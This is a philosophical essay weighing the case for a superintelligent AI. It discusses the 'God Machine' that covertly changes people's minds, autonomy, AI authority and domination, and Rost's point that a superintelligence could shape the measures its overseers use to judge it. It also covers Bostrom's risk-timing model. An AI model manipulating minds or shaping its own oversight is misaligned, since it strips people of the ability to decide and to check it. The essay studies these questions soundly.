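Suppose a man is about to stab his neighbour. A passer-by would be right to stop him by seizing his arm. The machine stops him by interfering with his mind, which is more intrusive, but anyone who imagines her own daughter as the neighbour may not care much about the difference.

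The prison test is harder to accept than the intervention itself, because it ties the machine to the law of the day. Under the American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, a person who sheltered a runaway slave could go to prison for six months. A God Machine that applied the test then would have changed the minds of people who planned to hide runaways, and they would have credited their moral education for the change. When people can break laws, those who discover that a law is wrong can act on it. A shorter list of forbidden acts would avoid most of this problem, and murder, torture and rape would be on almost anyone's list.

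Now suppose a woman is about to marry a man who would make her miserable. He isn't violent, and they have no children. The AI has studied many similar couples and correctly predicts that they would divorce bitterly in six years. The night before the wedding, it changes her mind, and in the morning she feels she has reconsidered on her own. Many people who would welcome the AI's help against murderers would probably say it had wronged her.

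The main reason is that the marriage would chiefly have hurt the woman who was choosing it. Changing the details moves the intuition:

- The AI tells her what it expects and why. She can argue with it, and she can marry him anyway. Nobody has taken a decision from her, and she might be angry if it knew and kept silent.
- The man will beat her. The case for stopping the wedding becomes much stronger, though it would still be better to warn her or restrain him than to alter her feelings.
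- Years ago, after an unhappy first marriage, she asked the AI to stop her if she ever fell for the same sort of man. Now she resembles Ulysses, although he was bound for an afternoon and she has had years in which to become someone who wants different things.

Savulescu and colleagues propose an account of autonomy that would make it easier to justify stopping the wedding. They suggest that an autonomous choice must arguably satisfy a rational desire. A desire is rational if a person has it while she has all the relevant available information, makes no relevant errors of logic and vividly imagines what each alternative would be like. If a choice fails this test, stopping it may not violate autonomy, even when a competent adult hasn't consented.

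They apply this test to grave wrongs, but hardly any marriage would pass it, because few people vividly imagine life with the other candidates before they accept a proposal. If people who failed the test lost their claim to decide, the AI could cancel most weddings without infringing anyone's autonomy. The test may describe an ideal way of choosing, but it is a poor guide to which choices other people must respect.

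Savulescu and Persson quote John Stuart Mill in support of their machine. Mill wrote that the only purpose for which anyone may rightfully exercise power over a member of a civilized community against his will is to prevent harm to others. He added that the person's own good is not a sufficient reason. This principle might let the machine stop a murder, but it would not let the machine interfere with the bride for her own good.

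### Mill and the adviser who is almost never wrong

Mill defended this principle in *On Liberty* (1859), partly on the grounds that people are fallible. He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes that he cannot be wrong about it, and that when the public interferes in someone's private life, it probably does so wrongly.

Suppose a woman is right about 70 percent of the yes-or-no questions in her life, a superintelligent AI is right about 99 percent, and their mistakes are independent. The AI will be right and the woman wrong on 29.7 percent of the questions (0.99 × 0.30), and the reverse will happen on 0.7 percent (0.01 × 0.70). They will therefore disagree on 30.4 percent of the questions, and the AI will be right in about 98 percent of those disagreements (29.7/30.4). If she wants true answers, she should nearly always defer to the AI when they disagree.

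Part of Mill's argument still holds. He also thought that people who never hear a true belief challenged hold it as a dead dogma, without knowing the grounds for it. People who got all their answers from an AI would be in that position. But they can weigh this drawback against the benefit of being right, and most patients already take medicines they don't understand.

Mill's argument from individuality doesn't depend on how often anyone makes mistakes. He says that people exercise judgement and self-control only when they choose, and that a person who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an ape's talent for imitation. He imagines human-shaped automatons that build houses, fight battles, try cases and even say prayers, and he thinks it would be a considerable loss to exchange even the men and women of his own day for them. He says a person's own way of arranging his life is best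 because it is his own, even if it is not the best in itself.

If Mill is right about this, a perfect adviser would make no difference. Even if the AI could tell the woman which marriage would make her happiest, a husband it chose for her would not be her own choice.

One might object that individuality requires choice rather than error. The AI could remove every unsuitable man and still leave her twenty good ones to choose from. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), held that autonomy requires a range of worthwhile options and has value only when people use it to pursue something good. On that view, people lose nothing of value if they can no longer choose murder.

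Marriage is less simple, because whether a man is a bad option for this woman depends partly on what the two of them make of the marriage. Anyone who removes options from her list also decides a large part of her life. Still, the objection shows the limits of Mill's argument, which protects her mistakes only because it protects her authority to decide. If she agrees with the AI and calls off the wedding, she avoids a mistake and loses nothing that Mill cared about.

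### A wiser ruler

Mill's argument offers less protection in politics, because voters decide for one another as well as for themselves. Control of the God Machine is a political problem. When Harris asked how anyone could regulate or review the machine, Persson and Savulescu suggested regular review by an elected assembly. But they would keep some acts permanently forbidden and others permanently allowed, and the machine would interfere if the assembly's members were about to decide otherwise. It would then be overruling legislators who might think they had persuaded one another.

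Such a machine would certainly have power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes de facto authority from normative authority. A state has de facto authority when it keeps order and people generally obey because many of them think it is entitled to rule. Normative authority requires more than that belief. An AI with a good record could easily acquire de facto authority, and Raz's theory seems to give it normative authority as well.

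According to Raz's normal justification thesis, one party normally has authority over another if the second would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by treating the first party's directives as binding than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a driver who doesn't want to kill anyone does better to obey the speed limit than to decide what speed is safe at every bend. The thesis doesn't require consent or a vote. If a superintelligence knew better than any council where to build a flood wall, and better than any ministry how to prevent a recession, it would seem to have authority over both.

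Raz adds an independence condition, which limits this authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. That includes the purity of drinking water but not the choice of a spouse. Many political questions fall between these two. A town has little reason to insist on choosing the site of its flood wall if it would choose the wrong one. But it seems more important for a country's people to decide for themselves whether to have an official religion, or whether to spend less on the old and more on schools. Yoshua Bengio in effect treated such questions like the choice of a spouse when he refused to give up human sovereignty even to an AI that knew what people would want.

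The independence condition identifies the disagreement but doesn't settle which matters people should decide for themselves, so it doesn't prove him right. Someone who cares mainly about results will leave people fewer decisions.

Raz's theory also supports less authority for the AI than it first appears to, because advice differs from a binding directive. A person weighs advice along with everything else she knows, while a binding directive is supposed to replace her own judgment. If a town would build its wall in the right place after reading the AI's report, making the report binding adds nothing. Binding directives are useful mainly when people must act together and some would refuse or delay, as with taxes or a quarantine.

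The political philosopher David Estlund objects to treating knowledge as a right to power, a mistake he calls the expert/boss fallacy. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies that the expert may well be correct, but that doesn't make him the boss. A nutritionist may know exactly what her neighbours should eat, but she has no right to padlock their refrigerators. The rabbis who overruled a voice from heaven relied on the same distinction.

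Estlund argues, in part, that political power needs a justification that all reasonable points of view could accept, and that people can reasonably disagree about who is wise. A superintelligence might weaken this argument, because after thirty years of correct answers to every question people could check, it would be hard to reasonably deny its expertise. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, raises a similar problem for Robert Dahl, who argued against rule by wise guardians partly because no group had ever shown the necessary competence. If an AI did show it, defenders of self-government would have to argue that people have a claim to rule themselves even when someone else would do it better.

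### The kind master

They can draw such an argument from Philip Pettit's theory of freedom. Pettit thinks people are free only if nobody has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not anyone uses it. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets her do as she pleases is still unfree, because she needs his permission. As Rost notes, even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent ruler would dominate its citizens by this standard unless they could effectively contest what it did.

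This explains why the God Machine disturbs even people whose minds it will never change. In the 2012 story, it decides for itself which acts to block, so people are free to commit adultery only because the machine lets them. An AI that chose not to interfere would be a master in the same sense, since it could change its policy.

It isn't always clear who the master is. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that when an AI's built-in constraints coerce its users, the primary coercers are the people who decided how to align it, and the AI is only their means. By that reasoning, a company that aligned a godlike AI could dominate everyone living under it, however well the AI behaved. If no one could control the AI, it would give no human power over another, and everyone would be equally at its mercy. Some people might find that easier to bear than rule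 by a company, but Pettit's objection would still apply.

The problem with Pettit's standard is that it is based on power alone, regardless of how likely anyone is to abuse it. In the offer as described, people have good reason to believe that the AI is safe. A man dying of a disease that the AI could cure might agree that he would be living by its permission, but think this matters little compared with being alive. Pettit shows that the man would lose something, but not that it is worth more than his life.

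### The people who pay for the mistake

When a town council votes to delay replacing its lead pipes, the children who drink the water have no say, and their parents may have voted against the delay. In politics, the freedom to make mistakes often includes the freedom to harm other people, and that harm is large enough to be a separate argument for superintelligence.

An appeal to individuality doesn't answer this, since nobody chooses lead poisoning as part of their plan of life. But the children's claim is only to clean water. It could justify giving an AI control of the water pipes, or a veto over decisions that would poison people, without justifying government by AI. Courts already strike down laws without taking over the rest of government.

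Rost examines an arrangement of this kind. The AI at least tries to do its job, its authority covers one specified area, and existing governments keep everything else. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role, and they must reauthorize it periodically. Rost tests the arrangement against six requirements from political theory and AI safety research, and finds structural failures in four. Better institutional design might fix two of them, by keeping the AI within its area and ensuring society could function if it failed. Citizens also couldn't follow the AI's reasons or effectively contest its power, and Rost thinks fixing these two failures requires new political theory.

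His comparison with central banks explains why. Legislators who can't follow a central bank's reasoning can still question its governor, see whether inflation has reached the target and appoint someone else, so one check can be weak while the others work. Every check on a superintelligence would depend on its overseers' ability to judge its performance independently, so all the checks would weaken together. The superintelligence could also anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it, and people might need its help to tell whether those measures still captured what they cared about.

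This argument is convincing for a task like managing the world economy, but less so for repairing lead pipes. People may be able to easily check an answer they could never have found, as often happens with mathematical proofs. A doctor can measure the lead in a child's blood without understanding how the AI planned the repairs. Rost replies to such points that people may see the results without being able to tell whether the AI caused them. How serious that problem is depends on the task. People could have fairly good grounds for giving an AI limited power over a narrow job with a measurable result. The grounds get weaker as the job becomes vaguer, and are especially weak for running a country well.

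*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without comprehensible justifications look arbitrary even when they are correct, and that this erodes the beliefs legitimacy depends on. The argument is about whether people recognize an authority, and they can refuse to recognize a good one. But a ruler whose decisions look arbitrary will probably need more force or deception to get its way. To win willing cooperation, an AI would have to give people reasons they could follow, and once they could judge those reasons, it might as well advise them instead of ruling them.

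### When advice becomes rule

The obvious compromise is for the AI to advise and people to decide. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied this approach to COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Judges could consider the estimate, with warnings about the program's limitations, but could not let it determine the sentence. The rule made sense because a judge could form her own opinion. According to research Rost cites, COMPAS was no better than untrained volunteers at predicting reoffending.

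A superintelligent adviser would be much harder to overrule. A health minister who disagreed with it might be wrong 98 times in 100, like the woman in the earlier calculation. The first time people died because she had ignored its advice, their families would ask why. Her successors would learn to agree with it, and after some years the minister's signature would be a formality and the AI would be in charge, although no one had appointed it.

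Kim's view of this change is harsher. He thinks that working with a colleague requires at least some understanding of how the colleague thinks, and that people who could no longer understand an AI might become more like its pets, in the way that a dog can be given medicine without an explanation.

Unlike the dog, a public can dismiss its adviser. It can also ask for options instead of one recommendation, such as four health budgets with the likely effects of each. The minister would then trust the AI about the effects and answer to voters for the choice of budget. That works only if ministers and voters stay good enough at judging budgets to notice when the option they would have wanted is missing. They would need practice on real decisions, some of which they would get wrong, and the people harmed by those mistakes might reasonably ask why they had to suffer for the sake of practice.

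## The case for weakness and dependence

If a godlike AI ended human frailty, people would need each other less. Some would consider that a loss, because they think compassion, care and humility come from human weakness and would fade without it.

Pope Leo XIV makes this case in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a formal letter of papal teaching. He objects to the wish to be rid of human limits. The encyclical discusses AI in general, not superintelligence, but his argument is still relevant to it because a godlike AI could fulfil much of that wish.

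### Flourishing through limits

Leo complains that people now see incapacity, illness, old age, suffering and vulnerability mainly as defects to correct. He thinks people mature through these limits, and writes that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them." He says people who fail, fall ill or lose someone they love can gain a new wisdom and feel how close others are. Rowlands (2026), a theologian who spoke at the launch, said that people learn compassion, generosity and "healthy interdependence" partly through their limits.

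Part of this is true by definition, since nobody can comfort a person who is never distressed. The rest is a claim that people become compassionate by being weak or by looking after someone who is. Most readers can probably think of an example. But long illness also leaves some patients bitter and some carers exhausted, which Leo allows for by saying "often".

The person who learns may also be someone other than the person who suffers. One of Leo's examples is the illness of a loved one. A woman who nurses her husband through his last year may become kinder, but that does him little good.

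Leo also says that ending suffering entirely would extinguish love and desire, since people who love can lose what they love, and people who desire something have to bear not having it. Cardinal Fernández made much the same point at the launch, according to The Catholic Herald (2026). This is plausible if "entirely" is meant literally. A mother who would feel nothing at her son's death hardly seems to love him. But her love doesn't depend on his having leukaemia, and if an AI cured him, she would be just as able to grieve his death in a car crash. Leo's point does count against using AI to alter bereaved people's brains so that they felt no grief, which many people who would accept the cure would refuse.

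### Intelligence as the measure

Leo thinks treating one part of human life as an absolute is always a mistake. He compares this to one species spreading through an ecosystem at the expense of the rest. If intelligence becomes the measure of everything, it overshadows affection, commitment and relationships. He would judge a civilization by the care it offers, and he gives examples of small acts, such as reading stories to a child or keeping an elderly person company.

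It is a mistake to infer who matters from what intelligence can do, as some successionists do when they welcome the replacement of humanity by AI. People can want a superintelligence without making this mistake, just as a patient with a tumour can want the cleverest surgeon she can find without concluding that the surgeon's life is worth more than hers. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, a long and mostly critical commentary on the encyclical, agrees that balance matters but denies that it is a reason to stop maximizing things or being efficient.

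Leo therefore warns that if people treat the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they will find it easier to accept that some lives are less useful, less desirable or less worthy, and the most vulnerable will bear the "necessary sacrifices". He attributes this outlook to transhumanism, the movement to enhance people through technology, and to posthumanism, whose radical adherents expect humanity to surpass itself in a new evolutionary stage. The petition *Open Request for Dialogue with Pope Leo XIV on Posthumanism* objects that he conflates the two movements.

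Mowshowitz paraphrases the warning as a complaint that if people can improve, some people can be better than others. It reminds him of "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a government that weighs down the strong and distracts the clever to keep everyone equal. This is funny but unfair, because Leo believes that everyone has the same worth whatever they can do, so no enhancement could change it. He fears that people will stop believing this. Christian Transhumanism's *On the Magnificence of Humanity* rejects his view that the older Christian humanism is enough for a digital age, but repeats his warning with approval.

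Spectacles have not made people despise the short-sighted, but spectacles are cheap and nearly everyone who needs them wears them. A cure for ageing might be equally harmless if everyone took it, but people who refused it would be at risk. A woman of eighty-five with a walking stick, in a town where nobody else had been frail for a century, might find no ramps and little sympathy, since she could have taken the cure. That is a good reason to protect people who refuse, though a weaker one for everyone to refuse.

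### How much of this needs God

Some of Leo's claims make sense only to a believer. He says that people encounter God in their weakness, and that they truly become "more than human" only through God's grace. According to an essay in the National Catholic Reporter, limits also have a purpose, because God created people with limitations that drive them to need one another. If so, removing a limit undoes part of his plan. If there is no God, frailty is a by-product of evolution, and any compassion it produces is a lucky side effect.

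His other claims don't depend on belief in God, including the claims that people learn care by practising it and that intelligence is only one good among several. According to the National Catholic Register's article *Magnifica Humanitas*, which shares the encyclical's title, Leo starts his case against transhumanism from human limits, which every culture knows about without revelation, rather than from the belief that God made man in his image.

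In *Three cheers for Magnifica Humanitas*, Harcourt, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the secular case. He argues that human beings are special to one another before any theology explains why. Following the philosopher Cora Diamond, he points to habits so ordinary that people overlook them. People give each other names rather than numbers, treat a dead body with solemnity though its intelligence has gone, and bring to everything they do the knowledge that they were born and will die. This is a good answer to anyone who would rank people by intelligence, but it is a weaker defence of frailty, because people who no longer aged would still have names and faces, and would still bury their dead.

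Faith can also lead to the opposite conclusion. In an earlier speech, Leo followed Saint Francis in calling death a sister. In *Pope Leo Flatters Sister Death*, Cannon (2026), a co-founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, answers that "We are at war with death." He notes that Jesus commanded his disciples to raise the dead, and he regards technology as one of the works that faith requires. A different essay in the National Catholic Reporter approves of Leo's defence of finitude but, drawing on the Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin, objects that Leo assumes human nature is fixed when humanity is still evolving through its technology.

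Mowshowitz finds it "pretty rich" for a pope who promises eternal heaven to say that finitude doesn't diminish people. Leo could reply that eternal life is a gift from God that no technology could provide. Mowshowitz still has a point, because declining the cure and dying at eighty-five is a greater sacrifice for an unbeliever, who expects nothing afterwards, than for a believer who expects a better life.

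### Sandel on gifts

The American political philosopher Michael Sandel made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on heaven. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he objects to parents genetically designing their children. He thinks they would lose the sense that a child is a gift, and with it what the theologian William F. May calls an "openness to the unbidden". In his view, parents learn humility from having to love a child whose talents they couldn't choose.

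Sandel also expects that people who could choose their children's traits would become responsible for those traits, so others might blame a mother for having a child with Down's syndrome. Successful people would find it harder to see their talents as luck, and that luck is a large part of why they owe anything to the less fortunate. He compares this to health insurance, in which people share the cost of illness because nobody knows who will fall ill. If the healthy knew they would stay healthy, they would leave the scheme.

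Sandel thinks a gift doesn't need a giver, since people talk about a musician's gift without deciding whether it came from God, nature or chance. A theological commission at the Vatican (2026) also made "the gift of life" its answer to transhumanism, but it meant a gift from God. Both versions of the idea have trouble with bad gifts. The gene for Huntington's disease is as unbidden as perfect pitch, so being unbidden can't be a sufficient reason to keep something. Sandel's insurance argument also weakens if a godlike AI cures everyone, because there would be no sick people for the healthy to abandon.

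### MacIntyre on dependence

Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) is more relevant to the offer. MacIntyre was a Catholic convert, but he begins his argument with biology, including a long discussion of dolphins. He complains that moral philosophers usually write as if everyone were a healthy adult, though everyone starts out helpless and most people end up frail.

MacIntyre argues that nobody learns to reason independently without help. A child learns to stand back from her own desires because parents and teachers look after her and correct her, without knowing what they will get in return. Adults also go on making mistakes and need friends to notice them. Everyone therefore owes care to others, but usually cannot return it to the people who cared for them, or in the same amount. A woman whose parents brought her up may later nurse a disabled neighbour. He thinks such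 networks of giving and receiving survive only if people have certain virtues, including generosity and the ability to accept help without resentment.

Medical immortality would leave some dependence in place, because babies would still be helpless. In a steady population, each couple would still raise two children on average, however long they lived. But twenty years of raising children take up a quarter of an eighty-year life and only a fiftieth of a thousand-year one. For the other 980 years, a family might have almost no one who needed care.

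Depending on the AI would be the greater change. People would receive a great deal from it and could give it nothing it needed. If it also cared for children and kept lonely people company, everyone would receive care, but no one would need the giving that MacIntyre describes. This is the strongest version of the case because it requires neither belief in God nor the view that illness is good.

The argument also doesn't depend on what AI is like inside. In paragraph 99, Leo says that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and do not know from within what love or friendship means. In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström disputes the same paragraph's claim that AI only imitates intelligence. He replies that human brains also consist of mindless particles, and that Leo can escape this comparison only by appealing to a soul. Häggström may well be right,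 and an AI might one day care about people sincerely, but it still wouldn't need anyone to feed or nurse it.

### Smallpox

If limits make people better, medicine would seem to make them worse. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination ended it. It must have given their families countless occasions for compassion, and nobody wants those occasions back. (Nor do people who praise the present amount of illness ask for more of it, which philosophers have turned into a test for bias.)

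Leo would surely side with the doctors. The encyclical welcomes technology that relieves suffering, and the National Catholic Bioethics Center's *Bioethical Insights in Magnifica Humanitas* stresses that he doesn't oppose technological progress. But he lists illness among the limits through which people mature, so he needs a reason to cure leukaemia that isn't also a reason to cure ageing.

Sandel distinguishes medicine, which he thinks restores or preserves natural human functions, from enhancement, which goes beyond them. Kass, who also wanted doctors to leave the human lifespan alone, relied on a similar idea. The distinction works for a broken leg but is harder to apply to old age. Heart disease, cancer, Alzheimer's and brittle bones are all diseases, so a doctor who treats any of them is healing. An AI that cured them one after another would have removed much of what ageing does to people,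 even if none of the cures was intended as an enhancement. Vaccines are also hard to classify, because they give a healthy child a resistance she never had.

### Goods that answer an evil

Compassion is one of the best reasons to accept a cure, because compassionate people want suffering to end. A nurse who hoped her patients would stay ill so that she could keep being kind to them would not be kind. Preserving suffering for the sake of compassion makes even less sense than leaving buildings burning so that firefighters can keep being brave.

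In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), the philosopher of religion John Hick argued that a good God might allow pain and danger because people would have no chance to develop courage or compassion without them. Even if this argument justifies a creator's choice of what kind of world to make, it doesn't excuse a doctor who withholds a cure so that the patient's family can develop these virtues.

But much of the care that Leo praises isn't a response to any evil. A child who wants a story, a beginner who needs a cello teacher, and a man who would like company at dinner all depend on others without suffering. Nobody has to preserve disease to keep this kind of dependence.

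### Asking the people who suffer

Arguments for the value of suffering often come from people who are well. Leo does quote the psychiatrist Viktor Frankl, an Auschwitz survivor who wrote of prisoners entering the gas chambers upright and praying. Frankl had every right to write this, but those prisoners did not live to give their own opinion, and nobody treats their dignity as a reason to tolerate the camps.

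When researchers do ask, the answers are mixed. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported in 1999 that more than half of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Many deaf people who sign regard deafness as a language and a culture, and don't want a cure. These answers support Leo against anyone who assumes that a limited life must be bad. But they don't show that people with painful or fatal illnesses want to keep them, and people with advanced dementia can't take part in interviews.

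Offering each person the cure would also be a way of asking whether they want it. Deaf people who value being deaf could decline, and the man with the brain tumour could accept. Anyone who would withhold the cure from everybody has to explain why that man should go without it for the sake of other people's compassion.

### Relief and finitude

Leo answers that it is right to try to relieve suffering and also wise to acknowledge "our fundamental finitude". Hardly anyone would disagree, so this is a poor guide. Relieving suffering is an action and acknowledging finitude is an attitude, so the two need never conflict. For example, a woman could take the cure for ageing and still fully acknowledge that she might die in an accident.

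He offers a more useful test a few paragraphs later, where he accepts technology that relieves suffering as long as people don't give up "the capacity for relationship and love". Curing Alzheimer's passes easily, since the disease damages that capacity. Curing ageing seems to pass too, because a woman of two hundred could still love her friends. An AI that removed grief from the bereaved would probably fail, and so might one that brought up everybody's children. Leo probably wouldn't approve of the cure for ageing, though his argument from compassion doesn't explain why. He insists that humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", and in the speech that Cannon answered he asked whether science could guarantee that a life without death would be happy.

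The test is hardest to apply when people stop caring for one another gradually. Omnes, a Catholic magazine, observes that technology now comes with a promise of "less need for others". Suppose a daughter visits her father every week because his arthritis keeps him from shopping. If an AI cures the arthritis, she can visit simply because she likes him. If the AI also becomes the best company he has ever had, he may stop asking her to come, even though neither decided that she should stay away.

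## The case for using superintelligence against death and error

A father whose daughter stops visiting because an AI keeps him company loses her visits, but if he dies of heart disease, he loses everything else too. People who want superintelligence for its cures think deaths like his are so great a loss that preventing them could justify building it, even at considerable risk.

### What death takes away

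Most advocates of using superintelligence against death share the view, which the American philosopher Thomas Nagel set out in his essay "Death" (1970), that death harms people by depriving them of the good things more life would have brought. The ancient philosopher Epicurus had concluded that death can't be bad for anyone, because the living are not yet dead and the dead no longer exist to suffer. Nagel answered that some misfortunes never feel bad to the person who suffers them. A man whose friends betray him behind his back is worse off even if he never finds out. An intelligent adult who is left with the mind of a contented infant after a brain injury has suffered a terrible loss, even though he doesn't mind it, because of the life he would otherwise have led.

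On this view, how bad a death is depends on what the person would otherwise have had. Nagel noted that people find Keats's death at 25 more tragic than Tolstoy's at 82, but he denied that this made Tolstoy's loss insignificant. He thought a bad end may await everyone if there is no limit to how much life it would be good to have. Because that claim is conditional, it is compatible with Williams's view that more life would eventually stop being good.

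A cure for ageing would make death a greater deprivation. A woman who died at 85 in 1900 missed few years that anyone could have given her, but one who died of old age at 85 because she had no access to a working cure would miss centuries of life.

### The dragon

*The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2002) turns this view of death into a story about a planet ruled by a giant dragon that demands ten thousand people to eat every evening. People have fought the dragon and lost, and now they organise the deliveries efficiently. They always send the old, who in the story are as healthy as the young. When someone suggests building a weapon that could kill the dragon, a moralist objects that human nature is "truly and nobly fulfilled only by being eaten by it." People eventually build the weapon, and it kills the dragon. The king then grieves for everyone who died because they started so late.

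Bostrom concludes that stories teaching people to accept ageing made sense when nobody could do anything about it. Now that scientists can identify research that might slow ageing, he thinks such stories are "fatal barriers to urgently needed action."

The moralist sounds like a parody of Kass, and the fable works well against some of his arguments. Because the victims are healthy, nobody can argue that frailty has prepared them for death. But the fable works much less well against the argument from newcomers, which is the same whether a dragon kills people or they die of old age.

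### Errors on the road

Human error also kills. The World Health Organization estimates that road crashes cause about 1.19 million deaths a year, and drivers' mistakes contribute to most crashes. Driverless taxis allow an unusually direct comparison between human and machine drivers, because both do the same job on the same streets.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had about three crashes involving serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the roughly 58 that human drivers would have had over the same distance. For crashes with any reported injury, the reduction was 82 percent.

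Waymo takes its human crash rates from police reports, leaves out freeways, and adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The comparison may make human drivers look safer than they are, since they don't report every crash and Waymo doesn't correct the serious-injury figure for this. Still, Waymo is reporting on its own product, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that its cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Three crashes are also too few to conclude much about deaths alone.

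Even so, the difference is large, and passengers give up little for it. They still decide where to go, and driving mistakes are rarely part of what makes someone an individual. But a driverless taxi is far from a superintelligence, so its record supports using AI to prevent particular errors without showing that anyone needs a godlike one.

Road deaths come to about 3,300 a day, or roughly 2 percent of the 170,000 daily deaths from all causes that Bostrom cites. The case for superintelligence therefore depends mainly on disease and ageing.

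### Surgery or Russian roulette

The weapon in the fable doesn't threaten the people it would save, whereas superintelligence might kill them all. Bostrom (2026) asks how much of this danger people should accept for a cure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Yudkowsky and Soares maintain that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since everyone now alive will die anyway. He therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, in which a healthy player could put the gun down, and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. Without the operation, her risk of dying on any given day is small, but it adds up, and she will probably be dead within months. The operation may kill her, but it may also give her many years in better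 health.

Bostrom adopts a person-affecting view, judging outcomes by how they affect particular people, in this case those alive now. He leaves future generations for another paper and sets aside questions he calls arcane, such as the moral status of digital minds. He first compares only two options, launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it.

He assumes that without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is the rounded difference between a global life expectancy of roughly 73 and a median age of a little over 30. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. People would then live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

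Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, and refusing gives them 40. Launching gives more if:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97

Superintelligence would therefore increase average remaining life as long as the risk of extinction was below about 97 percent.

The general condition also allows for how good the years are. It uses four quantities:

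- m0 is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, here 1/40.
- m1 is the yearly risk of death after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- q0 is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
- q1 is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

At a constant yearly risk m, average remaining life is 1/m. Multiplying by quality gives quality-adjusted life years, which are years weighted by how good they are to live. Refusing is worth q0/m0 of these, and launching is worth (1 − x) × q1/m1. Launching is therefore better if:

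x < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

The table applies this condition to several possible futures, all compared with 40 years at today's quality.

| Average years left after success | Quality of each year | Risk below which launching is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | Same as now | 97% |
| 1,400 | A tenth as good | 71% |
| 60 | Twice as good | 67% |
| 60 | Same as now | 33% |

The threshold is so high because the assumed lifespan is so long. If AI cured many diseases but did not affect ageing, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent. That is still far more risk than most people would accept for an extra 20 years of life.

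### Putting the case for limits into the model

Bostrom's formula can also test the view that death or self-government makes life better, though he doesn't use it that way. Suppose the AI is certainly safe, so x is zero. Refusing it is then better only if q1/q0 is less than m1/m0, which is 40/1,400, or 1/35. That means a year of life after AI would have to be worth less than eleven days of life now.

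Hardly any defender of human limits believes that. Someone might agree with Scheffler that people with unlimited time would value things less, think that a world run by AI would be humiliating, and conclude that life in it would be only half as good. She should still accept the offer by this measure, since she would be trading 40 good years for the equivalent of 700.

Her case is much stronger if she denies that all the extra years count. Suppose a person has 40 more years that matter without AI and only 50 with it, because by then life has given them most of what it can. The threshold falls to 1 − 40/50, or 20 percent. If the extra years add nothing and life gets no better, no risk is worth taking.

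She could also reject the formula itself, which assumes that a life is worth the sum of its years. A novel isn't better for being thirty-five times as long, and a life may also have a shape that more years would spoil. Or she might think people should not trade away their right to govern themselves for any number of years. Anyone who believes either should say so openly instead of looking for a low enough value of q1. She would then have to explain why a dying man should care more about the shape of his life than about continuing it.

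### The full cup

The assumption that only 50 years count is a mild form of the full cup view, which holds that years far beyond seventy add little. Bostrom distinguishes that view from the "fair innings" idea in medical ethics, which is partly about fairness. If people normally lived to 500, someone who died at 200 might have had less than her fair share of life, even though on the full cup view she would have had all she needed by about seventy.

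Bostrom accepts that the full cup view would justify launching superintelligence significantly later. On that view, long life has much less benefit, and the young have the most to lose because a disaster could kill a woman of 25 before she had the years that matter, which a man of 80 has already had.

AI would still have value, because it could also improve the years that do count. A 30-year-old might have 40 such years left either way. If AI doubled their quality, her threshold under the formula would be 1 − 40/80, or 50 percent.

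Bostrom's main reply is that the view confuses old age with the problems that often come with it. Old people now often face illness, pain, loneliness and a poor outlook, so many understandably see little appeal in more years like that. They might still gain a lot from more years in restored health, with friends and family who could also expect to live long. He asks why life should stop being valuable to someone merely because she has already lived seventy years. He adds that even now, very old patients often place a high value on living longer.

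This is a good reply to anyone who judges the value of a long life by what old age is like now. It is less effective against Kass's tennis player or Williams's Elina Makropulos, who are not frail. Their trouble is supposed to come from having already done so much, and youthful health wouldn't undo that. But this worry gives no reason to set the limit at seventy, since a healthy woman of that age who still wants to learn Italian has not run out of things to want.

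### When to launch

Patients can also postpone surgery in the hope of getting a better surgeon. Bostrom likewise assumes that the risk of launching superintelligence falls as safety research advances, while people keep dying of ordinary causes.

Suppose launching a superintelligence today would carry a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, and research reduces that risk by 5 percent of its current level each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk from 50 to 47.5 percent, which adds about 35 years to the life expectancy of someone who survives the wait. But a person has about a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year and missing the launch, which lowers her life expectancy by about 17 years. The gain is larger than the loss, so waiting is worthwhile.

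Each further year of research removes less risk than the one before. Dying before the launch also becomes a greater loss, because the launch is more likely to succeed. With these numbers, the benefit of waiting longer equals the loss after 8.8 years, when the risk is about 32 percent. Launching at that point gives an average remaining life of about 774 years from today, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

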